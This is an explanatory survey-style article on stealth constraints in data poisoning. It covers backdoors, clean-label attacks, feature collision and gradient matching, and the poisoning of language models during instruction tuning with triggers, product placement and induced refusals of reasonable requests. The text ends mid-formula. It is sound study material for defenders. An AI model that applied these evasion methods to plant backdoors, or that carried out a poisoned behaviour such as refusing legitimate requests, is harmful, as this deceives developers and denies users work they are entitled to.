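# Stealth requirements in data poisoning threat models

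## What it means for poisoned data to go undetected

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build an image classifier, for instance, engineers assemble a training set of many pictures, each with a label naming what it shows. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far those answers are from the labels. Data poisoning means tampering with the training set so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Developers are vulnerable to it because they often do not produce their own data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes bots that collect examples from anonymous, unverified websites, so an outsider can corrupt a dataset by putting a file online and waiting for a bot to collect it.

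*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of the field, sorts poisoning attacks into three kinds by their goal. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. In an old example, an attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and a filter that trains on those messages starts to score legitimate mail as spam. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few specific inputs, such as one person's photograph in a face-recognition system, and leaves its other answers alone. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose.

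A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and most threat models for poisoning add that the tampering must go unnoticed. This usually means one or more stealth requirements, which are conditions that the poisoned data, or the model trained on them, must meet so that a given check does not expose the attack.

### A patch and a wrong label

The best-known backdoor would be caught by most of the checks a careful person might run. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first worked with images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened either a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label, such as 8 for a 7. They then trained an ordinary network on the original images and the altered copies together. With the single-pixel trigger, the network's error rate on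 clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a baseline with 99.5% accuracy. When that pixel was lit, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99.9% of the time, for all 90 pairings of true and false digit. The same method, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, made a traffic-sign detector mistake more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs.

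The patched copies in this example are called poisons. They are dirty-label poisons because their labels are wrong, whereas a clean-label poison has a label that a human checker would accept. Clean accuracy is the trained model's accuracy on untampered test data. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For backdoors, researchers usually leave out test inputs that already belong to the target class, because a model could read a patched 8 as an 8 without having a backdoor. The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, and the number of poisons is the absolute count.

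Suppose somebody receives the mixed training set and wants to know whether it is safe to use. Anyone who compares the labels with the pictures will find a 7 labeled as an 8. Software can do part of this work. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, lists automatic label checks, clustering of the model's internal representations, and influence analysis, which estimates how much each training example affects the trained model.

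Even with correct labels, a person could notice the patch in these poisoned images. Gu and colleagues made sure that the corner they used is always dark in clean digits, so that no clean image would trigger the backdoor, but this also makes the bright pixels conspicuous. The effect is similar on colour photographs, where *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes the usual black-and-white corner pattern as clearly visible and unnatural.

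Nobody will carefully inspect 50,000 pictures, so detection in practice depends on whether a simple filter can narrow the search. Turner and colleagues tested a crude filter on a training set of 50,000 pictures that contained 100 BadNets-style poisons. They trained a classifier on 1,024 examples known to be clean, then used it to rank the training pictures by loss. The poisons tended to rank high because their wrong labels produced high losses. The 300 highest-ranked pictures included about 20 poisons, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. About 80 poisons were still undetected, but a reviewer who had seen the same corner pattern 20 times, always with the same wrong label, would recognize the attack and know what to delete.

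Gu and colleagues set out to pass only one check, an accuracy test on clean data, and their digit classifiers passed it easily. On traffic signs, with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs alone fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who tested each class separately would have had reason to suspect a problem.

Poisoning can also be detected in the finished model. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their backdoored sign detector that fired only when the trigger was present. They had the trigger, so they could compare patched inputs with clean ones, which a victim cannot do. Neural Cleanse, a later defense, works without the trigger. It computes the smallest change that would push every input of one class into another, and a backdoor tends to make that change unusually small.

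### The attacker's problem, written out

All this fits into a single constrained optimisation problem, whose parts come from several published threat models. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, supply the central idea, the feasible set: the set of data points that would pass a given check. Goldblum and colleagues use an equivalent notion, a set of permissible poisons. The limit on lost accuracy comes from Gu and colleagues, whose user rejects any model below a minimum accuracy on held-out data. Put together:

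$$\max_{D_p}\; G(\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|\le m,\quad D_p\subseteq F_1\cap F_2\cap\dots\cap F_k,\quad A(\theta_c)-A(\hat\theta)\le\tau$$

Here $D_p$ is the poisoned set and $m$ is the largest number of poisons the attacker can place. $\hat\theta$ is the parameters from training on the clean data and the poisons together, and $\theta_c$ is the parameters from training on the clean data alone. $G$ is the attacker's goal, which is the attack success rate for a backdoor or the test error for an availability attack. Each $F_i$ is the feasible set of one check. For a label check, it contains the image–label pairs that a person would accept as correct. For visual inspection, researchers commonly use all images that differ from some clean image by at most ε per pixel, where ε is the perturbation budget. For a simple outlier filter, it contains every point within a fixed distance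 of its class mean. $A$ is clean accuracy, and τ is the loss of clean accuracy that the user will tolerate or fail to notice.

The problem is hard to solve because $\hat\theta$ is itself the solution to an optimisation problem, so the attacker must train a new model on each candidate poisoned set to find out what it achieves. Cinà and colleagues call this a bilevel problem, and much of the attack literature consists of approximations to it that take less compute.

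Adding a stealth requirement can shrink the attacker's options but never widen them, so it never helps the attacker in this problem. Its effect is the gap between the best results with and without it, measured as lost attack success with the same number of poisons or as extra poisons needed for the same success. The effect is zero if the best unconstrained poisons already satisfy the requirement. On the digits, the cap on lost accuracy came close to this case. Requiring labels to look correct has a much larger effect, since the plain BadNets recipe mostly stops working under that rule.

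The accuracy cap also conflicts with the goal of an availability attacker, who wants test error to rise, because the cap forbids a rise beyond τ. Cinà and colleagues conclude that such attacks are not feasible against a user who outsources training and validates the result. The only exception they mention is an attack that slows the model's answers without changing its accuracy. Gu and colleagues similarly object that a validation set would reveal an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which control of 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time.

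Real checks are more complicated than testing membership in a fixed set. Whoever runs a filter usually computes "normal" from the data at hand, including the poisons, so the attacker can move the boundary as well as stay inside it. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore separate fixed defences, whose feasible set does not depend on the poisons, from data-dependent ones. A repeated pattern can also expose poisons that would each look harmless alone. An automatic filter that drops a fifth of the poisons leaves the attacker with the rest, and the attacker can send more to compensate, whereas a person who recognises one poison may discard the whole source. The formula treats both kinds of detection as hard limits, which is reasonable for human review but somewhat too strict when the attacker faces only a filter.

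Steinhardt and colleagues count poisons relative to the clean examples, so their "30% poisoned data" means 30 poisons added to every 100 clean points, or 23% of the mixture. They also assume that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and all the clean data, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. An attacker without that knowledge has to guess the feasible sets, and will probably either be more cautious than necessary or overlook a check.

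### No checker, no constraint

Each $F_i$ in the formula corresponds to a check that a person or program actually performs. If nobody performs the check, $F_i$ contains everything and the requirement drops out. BadNets shows how stealth depends on who can inspect the data. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the victim sends a description of the network to an outside trainer and gets parameters back. The poisoned pictures never leave the trainer's machines, so the victim can't see their wrong labels and visible patches. The same pictures would make a poor attack on a dataset curated by hand, because the curator could notice both.

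Poisoned data does not have to fool human reviewers if it is scraped from the web without review. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studies models trained on noisy image–text pairs collected online, observes that attacks on ordinary supervised training require involved arguments about how the poisons got past human reviewers into the dataset. Datasets scraped without review need no such argument, and manually reviewing the whole collection would defeat the purpose of using uncurated data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) likewise treats changes that human annotators cannot discern as a strong property that attacks on uncurated data do not require. Neither argument rules out automatic filters, which work at any scale, so a web-scale attacker may still have to evade them.

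A stealth requirement can also apply only during training. Turner and colleagues point out that the trigger may not need to be hidden at test time, because the people who curate the training data need not be present when the attacker uses the backdoor. They therefore also measure the attack's success with a faint pattern in training and a full-strength one at test time.

Poisoned data can have clean, or correct-looking, labels for two reasons, only one of which is stealth. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for an attacker who has no control over labelling. This attacker leaves pictures on the web, a bot collects them, and somebody else labels them. Turner and colleagues instead assume an attacker who could write any label but chooses plausible ones because a human may inspect the data. The difference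 matters when a developer decides what to defend, because ending label audits would let the second attacker use wrong labels but would not help the first.

### One word, several meanings

Papers on poisoning seldom spell all this out, so "stealthy" means different things in different papers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, reviews 65 papers on poisoned language models. It found "stealthiness" used for a low poison rate, clean labels and resistance to detection, and some researchers also used it for unchanged performance on clean data. Of the 65 papers, 39 deal with the stealth of inputs and outputs, 28 with poison efficiency (how much an attack achieves at a given poison rate) and only 15 with clean labels.

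In the BadNets paper, Gu and colleagues call backdoors in neural networks stealthy because a network's behaviour is hard to explain. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, cite BadNets as an example of a non-stealthy attack because its changes to the data are easy to notice. These claims are compatible, since Gu and colleagues are describing the model and Zhao and colleagues are describing the data.

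Fendley and colleagues distinguish input stealth, which is how well the poisoned data escape notice, from model stealth, which is how well the model trained on them does. An attacker who controls the whole training process, like the one in BadNets, needs only model stealth. An attacker who contributes data to someone else's training run first needs input stealth, and may also need model stealth, because a defender can trace innocent-looking poisons through the activations they cause in the trained model. A low poison rate helps concealment by giving a reviewer fewer chances to spot a poison, but it is separate from both kinds of stealth and often just reflects how much data the attacker could reach. The formula represents it as the limit $m$.

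Papers define "clean-label" differently. Turner and colleagues require every poison to appear correctly labelled to a human, and they list "defensible", "plausible" and "visually indistinguishable" as earlier names for much the same restriction. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to any attack that changes the inputs and keeps the original labels. Turner and colleagues show pictures distorted so heavily that the original label no longer fits, and these would count as clean-label only under the looser definition.

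For each stealth requirement, the table lists the check that motivates it, the usual measure, and the result for a BadNets-style poison.

| Requirement | Who or what checks | Usual measure | BadNets-style poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label looks correct | Annotators, label auditors, software that compares label and content | Mostly a yes-or-no claim; in principle, the number of poisons whose label a person would reject | Fails |
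| The change is too small to see | A person looking at the single example | Perturbation budget ε | Fails: the patch is plainly visible |
| The poison survives human review | Reviewers who read a sample or a flagged subset | Poisons found per number of examples inspected | Fails: about 20 found among 300 in the test by Turner and colleagues |
| The poison survives outlier filters | Sanitization, which removes suspicious examples before training | Share of poisons removed; damage that remains after filtering | Weak: the wrong label raises its loss |
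| The poison survives quality filters | Automatic steps that drop low-quality data and were not designed to catch attackers | Share of poisons that remain; scores for fluency or grammar | Not applicable: these filters clean text |
| Clean accuracy stays intact | The user, with held-out data | Difference in clean accuracy from an untampered model | Passes on digits; patchy on traffic signs |
| The finished model looks normal | An auditor with access to the model | Scores from model-inspection methods | Not part of the threat model of Gu and colleagues |

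Several of these measures are proxies for something harder to measure. The perturbation budget records the distance between a poison and its original, but a reviewer never has the original and can only judge whether the poison looks odd on its own. For labels, Fendley and colleagues propose a direct measure called human label disagreement, which counts the poisons whose label a person would not have given. (Their printed formula adds 1 for every match, so it counts agreement instead.) They concede that collecting human labels takes real effort, and that attackers who claim clean labels instead keep the change imperceptible and assume that the human label would stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for images but fails for text, where inserting the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so attackers use synonyms or paraphrase to preserve it.

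Their formula for input stealth also has a gap because it averages a naturalness score over triggered test inputs, while the curator of a training set sees the training poisons. If an attacker trains with a faint trigger and attacks with a strong one, the score is computed on inputs that the curator never sees.

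## Labels that look correct

Anyone who compares the poisoned images in BadNets with their labels can detect the attack. Clean-label attacks are designed to pass that comparison, and what the attacker must do to achieve this depends on who assigns the labels.

When the defender does the labelling, as in the threat model of Shafahi and colleagues, the feasible set contains only pairs $(x, h(x))$, where $x$ is the attacker's input and $h(x)$ is the defender's label for it. The labeller can be a program, since developers of malware detectors often take their labels from other companies' antivirus software. When the attacker writes the labels and somebody checks them, as Turner and colleagues assume, the feasible set is wider and contains every pair whose label the checker would accept.

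It makes no difference whether the attacker or an annotator labels a clear photograph of a frog, because everybody will call it a frog. It does matter for borderline inputs such as a lukewarm film review, which could pass as positive or negative. An attacker who writes the labels can pick whichever suits the attack, while an attacker who only submits reviews must accept the annotator's decision. Automatic labelling gives the attacker another opportunity, because if an antivirus program misclassifies a file, the defender attaches the wrong label. Both situations occur in the training of language models. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI collects prompts from its customers, which gives an outsider control over the prompts alone, whereas academic projects such as Super-NaturalInstructions encourage anyone to submit whole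 datasets, answers included.

Either version rules out the two simplest attacks. One is label flipping, in which an attacker who wants a particular photograph of Alice recognised as Bob adds that photograph to the training set under Bob's name. A large network memorises the example and later repeats the error. The other is the ordinary dirty-label backdoor, which is a bigger loss to the attacker because it needs so few examples. Turner and colleagues reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and planted the backdoor with only 75 mislabelled pictures (0.15% of the set). Without wrong labels, the attacker has to change the model's answers using only examples that are individually correct.

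### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues managed this for targeted attacks in 2018. In one of their experiments, the attacker wants a network to mistake one particular photograph of an aeroplane for a frog. That photograph is the target $t$. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog, the base $b$, and alters it into a poison $p$ by solving

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

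Here $f(x)$ is the network's activations for the picture $x$ in the last layer before the output, which Shafahi and colleagues call the feature-space representation of $x$. The first term is small when the poison's activations are almost the same as the aeroplane's. The second is small when the poison's pixels stay close to the frog's, so that a human labeller will still write "frog". β sets the balance between the two terms. Both can be small at once because $f$ is so complex that slight changes to the pixels can change the activations a lot.

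The defender then trains on the poison with its correct label. In feature space, a point labelled "frog" lies among the aeroplanes, and the final layer has to shift its decision boundary to classify it correctly. The target lies beside that point and usually ends up on the frog side too. The attacker does not alter the target photograph, which is not in the training set.

This works best when the defender reuses a fixed pretrained network, a common practice when data are scarce. The defender freezes all the layers that compute $f$ and trains only the last one, so the attacker's collision persists throughout training. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, using 900 training pictures of each and one poison. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and every attack succeeded. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage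 points, from 99.5%. An earlier clean-label method had a 57% success rate on the same task. They acknowledge that the set-up partly explains the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so training could always find weights that classified the poison correctly. Doing so rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

When the defender retrains all the layers, a single poison fails. Training on a frog-like picture labelled "frog" corrects the quirk in the early layers that had made it resemble an aeroplane to the network. The poison's representation moves back among the frogs, the target stays with the aeroplanes, and the boundary hardly moves. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using about 50 poisons made from different base pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target. This succeeded about 60% of the time when the target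 was a bird and the poisons were dogs. For aeroplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with targets that the network already had difficulty classifying. Removing one ingredient at a time showed that the attack needed the optimisation, the variety of base pictures and the overlay together. The overlay also makes the attack less stealthy, since a labeller will notice it if it is too strong.

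Even these experiments started from pretrained weights and assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, pointed out that all earlier clean-label attacks relied on complete knowledge of the victim model, and looked for poisons that would transfer to unknown models. *MetaPoison* (2020) described feature collision as the dominant approach and returned to the bilevel problem that feature collision had avoided. Its method simulates a few steps of training on the poisons, measures the effect on the target, and adjusts the poisons accordingly. It produced the first successful clean-label attacks on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch, where the attacker has no pretrained $f$ with which to compute collisions.

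### Why a network ignores a trigger on correctly labelled pictures

The obvious way to plant a backdoor without mislabelling anything is to put the trigger on pictures that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, and it hardly worked. Even when they stamped the trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird by its beak and feathers, so it can fit these pictures without learning the trigger in the corner.

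The arithmetic behind this is easiest to see in a text classifier that counts words, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $s$. Wan and colleagues use such a classifier to reason about what makes a good poison. For a training text labelled "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

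where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger occurs. Training moves the weight against the gradient, so each example makes the trigger look more positive by an amount proportional to this fraction. Suppose the trigger occurs once in a text that the model already scores at $s=4$, meaning that it is 98% sure the text is positive. The fraction is then about 0.018. A negative text with $s=-4$ and a false "positive" label gives 0.98, roughly 55 times as much. Deep networks are not linear, but training them also gives the most weight to examples that they currently get wrong, and a wrong label guarantees such an example.

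Turner and colleagues therefore made the correctly labelled pictures harder to classify. One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic images, to shift each picture part of the way towards another class. The other adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a separately trained classifier fail on the picture. In both cases, they then add the trigger and keep the original label. With the adversarial method, 75 poisons gave more than 50% success on half of the classes, whereas the plain version was ineffective with fewer than 300. The attack also works without an exact copy of the victim's model. When they computed the perturbations on a different type of network trained on a different dataset, the attack was weaker but still clearly better than the plain version.

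Two further experiments support their explanation. During training, the loss on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger but stayed high without it, so the model was classifying these pictures almost entirely by the trigger. In the second experiment, they made the pictures harder to classify by adding random noise. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot ruined it. They think a picture with no recognisable content teaches the network only a weak link between the trigger and the class, which fails when the trigger later appears on a clear photograph of something else. A good poison contains features that compete with the trigger and point to the wrong class.

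Turner and colleagues found that images that were harder to classify made the attack more effective, but large distortions made the labels implausible, so the clean-label requirement limited how much they could distort the images. They chose the limit by inspecting images themselves and report that every image they inspected matched its label. This is weak evidence that an independent annotator would agree, because the researchers already knew the intended labels.

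### Clean-label attacks on images since 2019

Other researchers soon found the GAN version less effective. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a defence, reports an attack that poisoned 25% of the target class. At the stronger of two settings, the attack success rate was 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The defence reduced both rates to about 12%. At the weaker setting, the attack planted no backdoor. The paper describes this weakness as a trade-off for being inconspicuous.

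Clean-label attacks are less effective partly for a reason unrelated to how easy the pictures are to classify. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who can reach only some of the victim's data. Success dropped sharply when all the poisons came from a single class, including when that class was the target and the labels were therefore clean. Because networks use every feature that helps them, the model learns to recognise the trigger together with natural features of the class, such as a bird's feathers, and the trigger works less well when the attacker later presents it without them. Dirty-label attackers can avoid this by spreading their poisons over many classes, but clean-label attackers can poison only pictures of the target class. Like Turner, Li and colleagues suppressed the natural features with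 small perturbations, but they computed them with CLIP, a general model pretrained on pictures and captions, so the attacker needs no model trained on the victim's data.

*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) compares methods of attacking a face-recognition network fine-tuned on photographs of ten volunteers. The attacker wanted the network to recognise one person as another when the first person wore sunglasses. The baseline attack added correctly labelled photographs of the target person in sunglasses. It had a 0% success rate for four of five pairs of people, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the target person's pictures.

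They then hid the trigger by using altered photographs of the target person without sunglasses. Feature matching, a descendant of the feature collision in *Poison Frogs*, had a success rate of at most 31% on those four pairs, and the *MetaPoison* algorithm had 0%. Gradient matching, a later technique, reached 85% to 99% at the larger of two perturbation budgets. It first computes how mislabelled poisons would change the network's parameters. In this case, those poisons are photographs of the first person in the pair wearing sunglasses, labelled with the target's name. The attacker then adjusts correctly labelled photographs until training on them changes the parameters in nearly the same direction. This recovers much of the effect of a wrong label, but the attacker needs a model similar to the victim's and pictures of the first person wearing the trigger. On animal photographs, with a tennis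 ball beside a cat as the trigger, the same technique never exceeded 37%. Dao and colleagues suspect that sunglasses work better because they cover the eyes and nose, which a face-recognition network relies on, while a ball leaves the cat fully visible.

For the fifth pair of people, the simple baseline reached 81.5% attack success, but the network also made the attacker's desired mistake 26% of the time when the training set contained no trigger pictures. Some photographs of the target person probably showed eyeglasses that resembled the sunglasses. When a trigger already makes the network favor the target class, some of the measured attack success would have happened without poisoning.

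The most recent results show a much smaller disadvantage for clean-label attacks. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes clean labels as making the attack harder, because the trigger has to compete with the natural content of the pictures. But it reports up to 95.72% success on CIFAR-10 with 20 clean-label poisons, or 0.04% of the training set, which is fewer than the 75 mislabelled pictures in the BadNets reproduction by Turner and colleagues. The trigger is a fixed, faint pattern derived from general assumptions about natural images, so the attacker trains no model and sees no data before designing it. The comparison with BadNets is loose, because the networks, triggers and training recipes differ, and an attacker with an equally good trigger and freedom to write wrong labels might need even fewer poisons.

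On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues needed 520 poisons, or 0.4% of the training set, to reach a success rate of just over 83%. If the classes are equally large, each has about 1,300 pictures, so the attacker controls 40% of the target class. When there are many classes, poison rates over the whole dataset make clean-label attacks look less demanding than they are. An attacker who can only alter existing pictures also can't poison more pictures than the target class contains, which caps the poison rate at 1% when there are 100 equal classes.

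*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 such methods for image classification. It sorts them by whether the attack contains a trigger, and compares their effectiveness, stealth and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and access. It also proposes a standard format for reporting results to make studies easier to compare. This would especially help with the poison rate, which some researchers calculate over the whole training set and others over the target class.

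### The price in text

Wan and colleagues compared clean-label and dirty-label poisoning of language models during instruction tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns from instructions paired with answers. They used about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, and spread the poisoned examples across five of those datasets. The trigger was a name, and the attack succeeded when the model classified a negative text containing that name as positive. They tested this on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data.

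With 100 dirty-label poisons, roughly 2% of the training data, the models misclassified 92.8% of these texts. With 100 clean-label poisons, they misclassified 55.6%. The rate rose to 71.6% with 200 clean-label poisons and 77.6% with 400, about 8% of the data, still below the rate for 100 dirty-label poisons. A smaller model with 770 million parameters misclassified only 24.8% in the clean-label setting.

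Wan and colleagues' method for choosing clean-label poisons follows from the gradient formula. They searched for texts that had the label "positive" and mentioned the name often, but that an existing language model rated strongly negative. Many of the results were mislabelled, so they removed those by hand. The remaining texts were often only marginally positive. Text attackers thus end up with poisons that are close to being mislabelled, much as Turner and colleagues did with images. Wan and colleagues argue that clean-label poisons would still work if the victim discarded the labels and wrote new ones. This seems optimistic for marginal cases, since a second annotator might well call some of them negative.

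*Efficient Trigger Word Insertion* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the most often quoted figures for how much data an attacker needs to poison with dirty and clean labels. Zeng and colleagues inserted a single word into selected training texts for classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model. Fendley and colleagues summarise the result as 90% success from poisoning 0.145% of the data with dirty labels or 1.5% with clean labels. These percentages are not directly comparable, because Zeng and colleagues state that their clean-label rates are shares of the target class alone, while the 0.145% is a share of the whole training set. The figures may also come from different datasets, since the detailed results give 0.145% for film reviews and 1.5% for news articles.

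The numbers in the paper allow a corrected comparison. On film reviews, 10 dirty-label poisons gave 90.19% success. If 10 poisons are 0.145% of the data, there were about 6,900 reviews. The clean-label attack needed 3% of the target class for 93.46% success, which is about 100 poisons, or 1.5% of the whole set, if half the reviews were positive. The tenfold difference in the review by Fendley and colleagues is therefore about right for film reviews, though more or less by accident. On news articles, which fall into four categories, 10 dirty-label poisons gave 97.35% success. The clean-label attack needed 1.5% for a success rate above 95%, which is about 470 poisons if the share refers to the target class. One sentence in the paper gives the figure as 1.5% of the total samples, which would be nearly 1,900. On either reading, the clean-label attack needed at least 45 times as many poisons on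 news articles as the dirty-label attack.

Zeng and colleagues optimised the inserted word, and the search settled on words that already suit the target class, such as words of praise for positive reviews. These words also shifted the predictions of untampered models, so part of the attack's success, as with the sunglasses, does not come from poisoning. Zeng and colleagues also showed the same preference for hard examples, choosing to poison texts to which the model gave a low probability for the target class. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) studies the choice of texts for clean-label attacks specifically.

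A factor of ten matters little to an attacker who can submit a hundred film reviews as easily as ten, but it matters much more to one whose contributions are capped or whose reviews a moderator reads one by one.

### When the label is a whole answer

All of this assumes that a label is one item from a short list. Language models that write free text learn from complete answers, and there is no fixed list of correct ones. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats the response as the label and calls a poison clean-label if it is meaningful and grammatical. It studies two attacks, one that trains a model to insert promotional content into its answers and one that trains it to refuse reasonable requests.

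This is a much weaker condition than the one for classifiers, because it concerns the form of the answer and not its quality. A stricter rule would require that a reviewer who has read the question accept the answer. Product placement could often pass, since a recipe that recommends a particular brand of olive oil is still usable. A refusal to answer a harmless question is grammatical, but the reviewer would have reason to reject it. An even stricter rule, that the answer must match what a human would have written, is useless here because two competent people will answer the same open question differently. The human label disagreement that Fendley and colleagues propose would therefore flag honest answers as well as poisoned ones.

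Poisoning is even harder to detect when the answers are opinions. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to bias a model, even on subjects that the training examples didn't cover. An honest annotator with strong views might have written any one of those answers, so a check that examines one question-answer pair at a time cannot find the problem, which lies in the collection as a whole.

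The requirement that labels look correct matters more when a question has a definite answer. In another of their attacks, Wan and colleagues set the training answer to the trigger phrase itself. One example asks how often a Chopin society awards its prize, and the poisoned answer is "James Bond" instead of "five years". Across their settings, inserting the trigger lowered the poisoned models' scores on unseen tasks by 39.3 points on average, compared with about 8 points for an untampered model. Any reader would reject these answers, so checking the labels would stop the attack completely.

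### Captions that nobody checks

Models that learn from pictures and text together use captions in place of labels. Where developers scrape the pairs from the web without review, the clean-label requirement no longer applies, and attackers can return to the easier method of mislabeling, here by pairing pictures with wrong captions. It is unclear whether the tenfold advantage holds for captions, because Zeng and colleagues measured it on classifiers with fixed categories.

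Human review would not help much even if someone paid for it. A web caption may give the photographer's name, the place or a joke instead of describing the picture, so a reviewer who rejected more than the most blatant mismatches would also discard many legitimate pairs. A program that scores how well each caption fits its picture would restore a form of label check.

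## Changes too small to see

A picture can have a correct label and still look tampered with, like the images with a bright corner patch in BadNets. Most clean-label attacks on images therefore also limit how far each picture may change, usually with a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may move from its original. A colour photograph stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and with ε = 16 anything from 104 to 136. Many researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so they write the same budgets as 8/255 and 16/255, or about 3% and 6% of the full range.

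The budget limits how much each number in a picture can change, but not how many numbers can change. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may alter all of them. Turning a single pixel from black to white breaks any budget in common use, even if the rest of the picture stays the same. The budget is popular because software can easily enforce it by cutting every change back to the allowed range, but it doesn't account for human eyesight. A change of 8 disappears in a photograph of grass but may show up as a grainy texture in a clear sky.

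For this reason, researchers often report perceptual measures as well. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) averages the squared changes over the whole picture and converts the result to decibels, with higher values meaning a closer match:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared change per value. If every value in a picture changes by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 decibels. If one pixel of a 28-by-28 handwritten digit goes from black to white, the PSNR is about 29. PSNR gives nearly the same score to a faint pattern and a conspicuous dot because it does not depend on where the changes are.

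The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in small windows of the two pictures, then averages the results. It handles texture better than PSNR, but a small patch in one corner affects only a few windows and hardly lowers the average. Moving the whole picture sideways by two pixels can lower the score a lot, although nobody would notice. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both pictures to a pretrained neural network and measures how far apart their activations are, using a comparison tuned to human judgements. This brings it closer to what people see, but neural networks also respond to patterns that people can't see, and many poisons exploit this. LPIPS can therefore rate two pictures as different when they look identical to a person.

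### Choosing the changes before training happens

The difficulty for the attacker is to find changes within the budget that still have an effect once somebody else has trained a model on them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, use the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker wants the system to accept one particular suitcase as safe, and can slightly alter a small share of the training pictures. A person looks over the whole training set and labels the altered pictures correctly. Written as an optimisation problem, the attacker's task is

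$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big(F(x_t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y_{adv}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),\quad |\Delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value}$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture of the suitcase and $y_{adv}$ is the answer the attacker wants, "safe". $F(x,\theta)$ is the network's answer to the picture $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. $\Delta_i$ is the change to training picture $i$, and it is zero for every picture the attacker does not control. This is the two-level problem described earlier, with the budget ε as the stealth requirement.

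Researchers have solved such problems directly for simple models like logistic regression. For a deep network, an exact solution is infeasible because the attacker would have to trace how a change to one pixel affects the first training step, how that alters the second, and so on through thousands of steps. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's random starting parameters, the order of the training pictures, or how the victim will randomly crop and flip them.

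MetaPoison's shortcut still takes a lot of compute, because it averages over 24 networks to avoid fitting the poisons to a single one. Geiping and colleagues put the total at roughly 8,900 epochs, or passes through the training data, while they trained their own victim models for 40 epochs.

### Matching gradients

If the picture of the suitcase were in the training set with the label "safe", it would push the network's parameters at each step in the direction that makes the mistake more likely. That direction is the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled picture, with its sign reversed. Geiping and colleagues avoid the two-level problem by asking correctly labelled pictures to produce a push in the same direction. They minimise

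$$B(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\;g_p(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

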